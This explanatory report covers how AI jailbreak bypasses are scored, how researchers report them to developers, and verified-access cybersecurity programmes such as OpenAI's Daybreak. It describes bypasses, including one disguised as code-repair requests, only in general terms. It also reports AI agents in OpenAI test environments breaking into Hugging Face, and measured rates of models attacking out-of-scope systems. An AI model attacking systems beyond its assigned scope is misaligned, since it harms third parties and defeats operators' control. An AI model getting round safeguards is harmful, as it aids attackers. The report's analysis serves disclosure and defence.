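| CJS scale | A bypass | Level 0 to 4 | Yes |
| CVSS base score | A software flaw | 0 to 10 | No |
| 0DIN's content tests | Prohibited content in an answer | 0 to 100, which feeds a score of 0 to 10 | No |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | A model's safeguards | Cost in dollars | No |

These measures can give different results for the same bypass without any of them being wrong. An easy bypass of a weak model could fail FAR.AI's test and still be rated CJS-0, because anyone could have got the same help from a model without safeguards.

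### Can the four scores be added together?

Adding capability gain to discoverability seems wrong because they measure different things. A simple sum would make a bypass score as dangerous just for being easy to find, even if it gave an attacker nothing.

The calculation makes more sense if the points work like logarithms. Suppose that the risk from a bypass is roughly the product of four factors:

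risk = gain × breadth × ease × availability

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(risk) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

If each point multiplies the risk by a fixed amount, such as three, then adding points is the same as multiplying the factors. A total two points higher would mean nine times the risk. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, which fits this reading.

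This is also why a zero for capability gain needs a special rule. If there is no gain, the product is zero whatever the other factors are, but a sum still includes the points from the other axes. Zeros on two of the other axes don't have this problem because they stand for small amounts rather than none. A technique that works on a single vulnerability can still do harm, and so can one that takes months to find.

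The logarithmic reading still requires a one-point rise to multiply the risk by the same amount on every axis, and no published data show that this holds for breadth and ease. The values are expert judgements, as they largely are in CVSS.

Two very different bypasses can also have the same total. Using the simplified axes from 0 to 4 again:

| | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
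| Secret technique that produces exploits no other model can write | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Well-known phrase that gets slightly better help than a free model gives | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A developer should fix the secret technique urgently and tell as few people as possible in the meantime. Keeping the well-known phrase secret would achieve nothing, and its fix could probably wait for the next routine update. Publishing the four scores beside the level would let readers see the difference, and CVSS scores already come with a short code that lists each component's rating.

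### Disagreement over the baseline

If the scale had existed in June, Anthropic and the government could still have reached different ratings. Anthropic would have rated the bypass as giving no capability gain, based on its tests of other models. An official who believed that the technique unlocked the full abilities of Mythos would have rated the gain a 4. The scale would not have shown which rating was right, but it would have made clear that they disagreed mainly about one number, which they could have settled by running the same tasks on Fable 5 and on public models.

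They would then have needed to agree on what counts as public. Attackers can use weaker models as they are sold, and the June outline of the scale explicitly includes those in the baseline. A grader would also have to decide whether to include models whose safeguards an attacker can get past for $300. Including them describes the attacker's options accurately, but it also means that poor safeguards at one company lower the ratings of bypasses at every other company with a comparable model.

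Severity also depends on the assumed attacker, since a well-funded group could build a system like AISLE's but a lone beginner could not. The criteria in Anthropic's draft include whether a bypass would help experts as well as novices, and the draft reserves the highest capability score for expert-level output or a major speed-up for experts. This is a sensible way to identify the most powerful capabilities, but it may give too little weight to a bypass that modestly helps a very large number of novices, which is one of the dangers developers' own cyber policies focus on.

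Testers could reduce some of these disputes by recording the comparison along with the rating. Unlike a bare CJS-0, a statement such as "CJS-0, measured against these eight models on June 30, with ten attempts each" would let another tester repeat the work and update it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal and self-grading

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for bypasses. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system resembles CVSS and grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria correspond closely to three of the axes in Anthropic's draft.

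The main change from the earlier draft is who supports the proposal. The Frontier Model Forum has six member companies. Four of them, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, worked on the earlier draft, and the other two are Meta and OpenAI. Membership does not by itself show that a company endorses the proposal or will publish ratings under it. If all six published ratings under it, a government could compare bypasses of their models without converting between company scales. SpaceX, which makes Grok, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, are not members.

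An industry scale does not solve the problem of self-grading, because the members are the companies whose safeguards have failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. They add that developers' grading rules are often secret and inconsistent, so one company might consider a finding very serious while another considers it minor. Anthropic's rules for its separate bounty programme for Constitutional Classifiers support the complaint about secrecy. The company decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" which bypasses qualify, and sets the payment with an internal rubric.

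A published scale improves on this, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's draft. Outsiders can apply a public rubric to the same finding and object if the developer's rating looks too low. Because the rules only allow a level to be raised, a company also can't argue for a lower level than a high total gives.

That rule gives the least protection in scoring capability gain, where developers have the most discretion. If the developer chooses zero, the scoring ends before anyone considers raising the level. Outsiders can check a zero only if they know which other models the developer tried and how it tested them. The scale also gives a confidential technique a lower discoverability score than a public one, so a company that persuades a researcher to stay silent can report a less severe bypass, although its model is just as vulnerable.

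Developers are well placed to make the first assessment because they can see how the safeguards responded, test a fix and search their records for other people using the same technique. Sending the details of a dangerous bypass to a large outside panel would also increase the risk of a leak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which the developer grades the finding and the researcher can appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would publish how often this happened. A developer that regularly graded its failures too leniently would then have to explain the pattern.

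Resilient Cyber goes further and proposes giving control of the scale to an organisation such as OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance. Its author has an interest in that outcome because of his role in AIVSS, but the same doubts about credibility have arisen in software, where some vendors maintain their own vulnerability scores.

### How researchers report bypasses

A bypass can be graded only if someone reports it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, wrote that many researchers kept quiet about the flaws they found, or told only one developer when several had the same problem. They were summarising a 34-author paper that proposed a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith research, rewards for finding flaws and a centre to pass reports to all affected companies.

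More than a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that most of these gaps remained. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting bypasses. Both companies required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement to report bypasses that produced help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement covered even bypasses the company had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division excluded bypasses from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they had such programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company then called xAI about a universal bypass that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

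Companies may not respond to reports because their staff are overworked, but there is also a legal reason. Scholars have warned that a developer may avoid recording its models' risks because someone could later use the record to sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason to ignore unsolicited reports.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic launched the programme after the government forced Fable 5 offline.

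They accept that researchers should not publish a dangerous technique before the developer can fix it. Under their proposal, researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers immediately. Developers would accept reports all year, publish their grading rules and share data on bypasses with one another.

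In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would receive bypasses from researchers, grade them on a standard scale and notify all affected developers and the relevant government agencies at the same time. Once the confidential period ended, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the developers support, and report how long each company took to fix its models. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to take part.

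Both men have a stake in the subject. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and could expect more work under such a system, and Barton-Cooper has had a serious report ignored. A clearing house would also be an attractive target for thieves, because it would hold working bypasses for many companies' models.

Bypasses that look like everyday work fit poorly into this kind of process. Researchers can usually describe a complicated technique in general terms without giving it away, but saying that someone asked the model to repair code gives away the whole June bypass. There is also disagreement about how long a fix takes. Google has said that problems with model behaviour need long-term work across several disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of bypasses. Anthropic's retrained classifier was ready within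 weeks, which supports their view that fixes can be fast, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests.

The clearing house might still have helped in June, when the White House learned of the bypass from a remark by Amazon's chief executive on a call about something else. Under the proposal, Anthropic and the government would have received the same report at the same time, with a rating from someone who worked for neither. The clearing house would have needed to run the researchers' code on other public models to rate the bypass before officials decided how to respond, and officials issued their order one day after the call.

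## GPT-6 Cyber and access for verified users

Classifiers and refusal training rely mainly on a request's wording, which rarely shows whether the person asking owns the code. A developer can instead check in advance who its users are and what they have permission to do, then relax the safeguards for those it approves. OpenAI does this through its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Daybreak customers. The model is a version of the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra with extra training in vulnerability research. The launch post, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, says this training also taught the model to stay within the scope researchers set.

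A security company with a verified identity may still have no right to test a particular bank's website. According to its help page on Daybreak, OpenAI limits approved customers to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI can verify a company once, but permission changes with every job, so OpenAI also relies on customers' legal promises and on monitoring.

### The Daybreak tiers

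Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red, which deal with different causes of refusal. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that system-level safeguards screen cybersecurity requests and sometimes block legitimate ones. Blue removes these safeguards for defensive work, such as investigating a break-in or analysing malware. The model may still refuse because of its own training, so Red adds models OpenAI has trained to refuse less. Red is for work that imitates an attack, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic calls this kind of work high-risk dual use.

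At the end of November, what each tier provided depended on the model:

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
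| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI generally requires more vetting for its newer and more capable models. A Blue customer who moves from GPT-6 Sol to the newer GPT-6.2 Sol goes back to the standard safeguards.

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved customers still get the standard safeguards until they switch on Daybreak, and some safeguards remain even in Red. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved networks by default. A stolen access key may therefore not be enough to use the model.

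### Separating refusals from ability

OpenAI's clearest figures on the tiers come from August, when it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber. It measured how often its models responded to advanced requests, such as getting around a login system or combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
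| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards added only half a percentage point, so the model's own training must account for most of the remaining refusals. These requests are the kind Red is for, so the result doesn't show how useful Blue is for the defensive work its customers do. OpenAI gave no equivalent figures for that work.

The 95.0% is a measure of willingness, not skill. A model's overall success depends on both:

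success rate = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those tasks

Suppose, with invented figures, that two models each succeed at 60% of the tasks they attempt, but one attempts 2% of all tasks and the other 95%. Their overall success rates are 1.2% and 57%, although they may be equally skilled. Dividing each rate by the share of tasks attempted does not fully correct for this, because the tasks a cautious model accepts may be easier than the ones it refuses.

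GPT-5.6-Cyber was not consistently more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's other August tests. It did better on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. On the harder ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best under the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

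Refusals also depend on the task. With Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 98% of the advanced requests but still wrote exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the benchmark's controlled setting may have made the work look more acceptable.

Testers can measure a model's ability more directly by switching its safeguards off, as AISI did with its hardest simulated network. GPT-6 Astra solved that network, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

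The main outside comparison of GPT-6 Cyber with Astra comes from the testing company Irregular. Riley reports that Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Both could be right if GPT-6 Cyber is usually better, but only slightly. Astra could hardly have come so close if it had refused most of the tasks, so the comparison presumably reflects skill rather than refusals. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests.

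The general model had improved much more between generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test in which models attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy tasks and Astra on 63%. If GPT-6 Cyber is only slightly better than Astra, Astra already has most of the skill that OpenAI reserves for Red customers. A bypass of Astra's safeguards could therefore be nearly as serious as unauthorised access to GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI gives both models its highest cyber risk rating, "critical".

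Results on real software are impressive but harder to interpret. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that they also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. To use these exploits, an attacker would first need ordinary access to the computer, but could then gain full control of it. The researchers exploited more than five times as many Linux flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase could come from a better general model, the cyber training, fewer refusals or a longer search.

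### Keeping the model within its scope

A trustworthy customer can still cause harm if the model attacks a system it shouldn't. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while carrying out an assigned task. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

It later built a test based partly on the incident. The model gets a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that are deliberately easy to break into but off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something outside its scope in 5.51% of graded runs, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. With the safety instructions OpenAI uses in its released product, GPT-6 Cyber made no out-of-scope attacks.

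The improvement helps honest customers, who might otherwise be responsible for an attack they never asked for. It does little to stop dishonest customers, because the model keeps to the targets a user lists and they can list someone else's server.

### Anthropic's and Google's programmes

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. Riley reports that in October 2026 Anthropic expanded it to three access tiers and merged Project Glasswing into it. Anthropic's July rules prohibit even vetted professionals from doing some kinds of work, such as making ransomware. OpenAI's policy relies more on permission, forbidding security work that the customer isn't authorized to do or does with malicious intent.

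The companies also differ in what they give approved users. Anthropic gives them its public model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos. Similarly, Google's Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails. OpenAI both reduces the safeguards on its general models and trains separate cyber models. A separate model lets OpenAI reduce refusals for approved customers without making the public model more permissive, but it also gives the company another powerful model to test and protect.

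### The case for verified access

Defenders need some of the help that general models refuse. For example, a security team may have to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had encountered high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI also argues that defenders have limited time to prepare before attackers use similar AI at scale.

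Vetting can make attackers much rarer among the people who get this help. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. The developer approves 80% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers:

| | Honest people | Attackers | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Approved | 7,920 | 5 | 0.06% |
| Turned away | 1,980 | 95 | 4.6% |

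The developer has turned away 95 attackers and 1,980 honest applicants, and the five attackers it approved can now ask for exploits. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm those five could do with the model and how likely monitoring is to catch them. Stricter vetting would let in fewer attackers but turn away more honest applicants, much as a stricter classifier blocks more harmless requests.

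### Objections and replies

Verified access may leave out the people with the fewest resources. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that verified access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on have no corporate security budget. He welcomes a head start for defenders, but thinks everyone else's software must also be able to withstand similar models once they are widely available.

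OpenAI has tried to address this. Its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to open-source maintainers, non-profits and operators of critical infrastructure, though it does not guarantee funding or access to any particular model. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme that lets organisations benefit through their existing security providers. People without access also benefit when approved users find flaws in shared software. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the 81 Firefox flaws, and anyone who updates the browser gets them. But somebody has to check and repair each reported flaw, and that work had already become the bottleneck in Project Glasswing.

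These measures do less for independent researchers. In August, OpenAI said approved individuals could use both tiers. By the end of November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red access as an exception. Blue is a poor substitute for Red for researchers who write exploits to prove that flaws are real, because GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue still refused nearly all the advanced requests in OpenAI's August test. OpenAI said in November that it was giving more individual researchers early access to Astra through Blue, but at the end of the month its help page still listed standard safeguards for most Blue users of that model.

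Foreign defenders may have more trouble getting approval. OpenAI's help page does not list nationality as a factor, but it does list "risk considerations", which could cover it. A developer's judgement about whom to approve may also not be final. US officials distrusted Project Glasswing partly because Anthropic had added a South Korean company that they suspected of ties to China.

With reliable identity checks, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans in the United States under the June export order, but foreign defenders would still have lost access. The government might find it easier to impose such an order if most American customers kept their service.

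Verification also requires applicants to prove that their work is legitimate. A student or freelancer may have a good reason to test software but no employer to confirm it, and OpenAI decides whether the evidence is enough. The alternative is to give everyone access until they do something wrong, which is hard to defend for a model that can write hundreds of working exploits. A reasonable compromise is to ask for more evidence as the work gets more dangerous. OpenAI broadly does this, requiring no evidence for ordinary code repair and the most for GPT-6 Cyber.

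Approved users can still misuse the model, and attackers can fabricate credentials or take over a real customer's account. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which make stolen passwords less useful, and monitors how customers use its models. Customers share responsibility for vetting because each organisation chooses which employees get access. A company could pass OpenAI's checks and still have a dishonest employee. Monitoring might catch them, but perhaps only after the model has written an exploit.

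### What changes for ordinary requests

Most people who want code repaired will never apply to Daybreak, and they don't need to, because OpenAI's standard service includes secure code review and patching. The standard safeguards therefore still have to distinguish a useful repair from an answer that gives an attacker too much help. A repair request from an unverified user gives the classifier no more evidence of the user's intentions than it did in June.

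Verified access makes some classifier mistakes less harmful. A security professional blocked by a classifier may be able to get help through Blue or Red, so a developer can restrict exploit-writing for the general public while hindering defenders less. But a programmer who triggers the same classifier while debugging is unlikely to apply to a security programme for one answer.

Software companies cannot pass their approval on to their customers. If a company with Red access sells a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model, its customers' repair requests go through the standard safeguards, because OpenAI forbids the company to use Daybreak in customer-facing products.

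OpenAI can also use what it knows about a user to make the safeguards stricter. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people could therefore send the same code with the same request, and Astra might help one and refuse the other. If Astra refused the second person because OpenAI had flagged them by mistake, rewording the request might not help.
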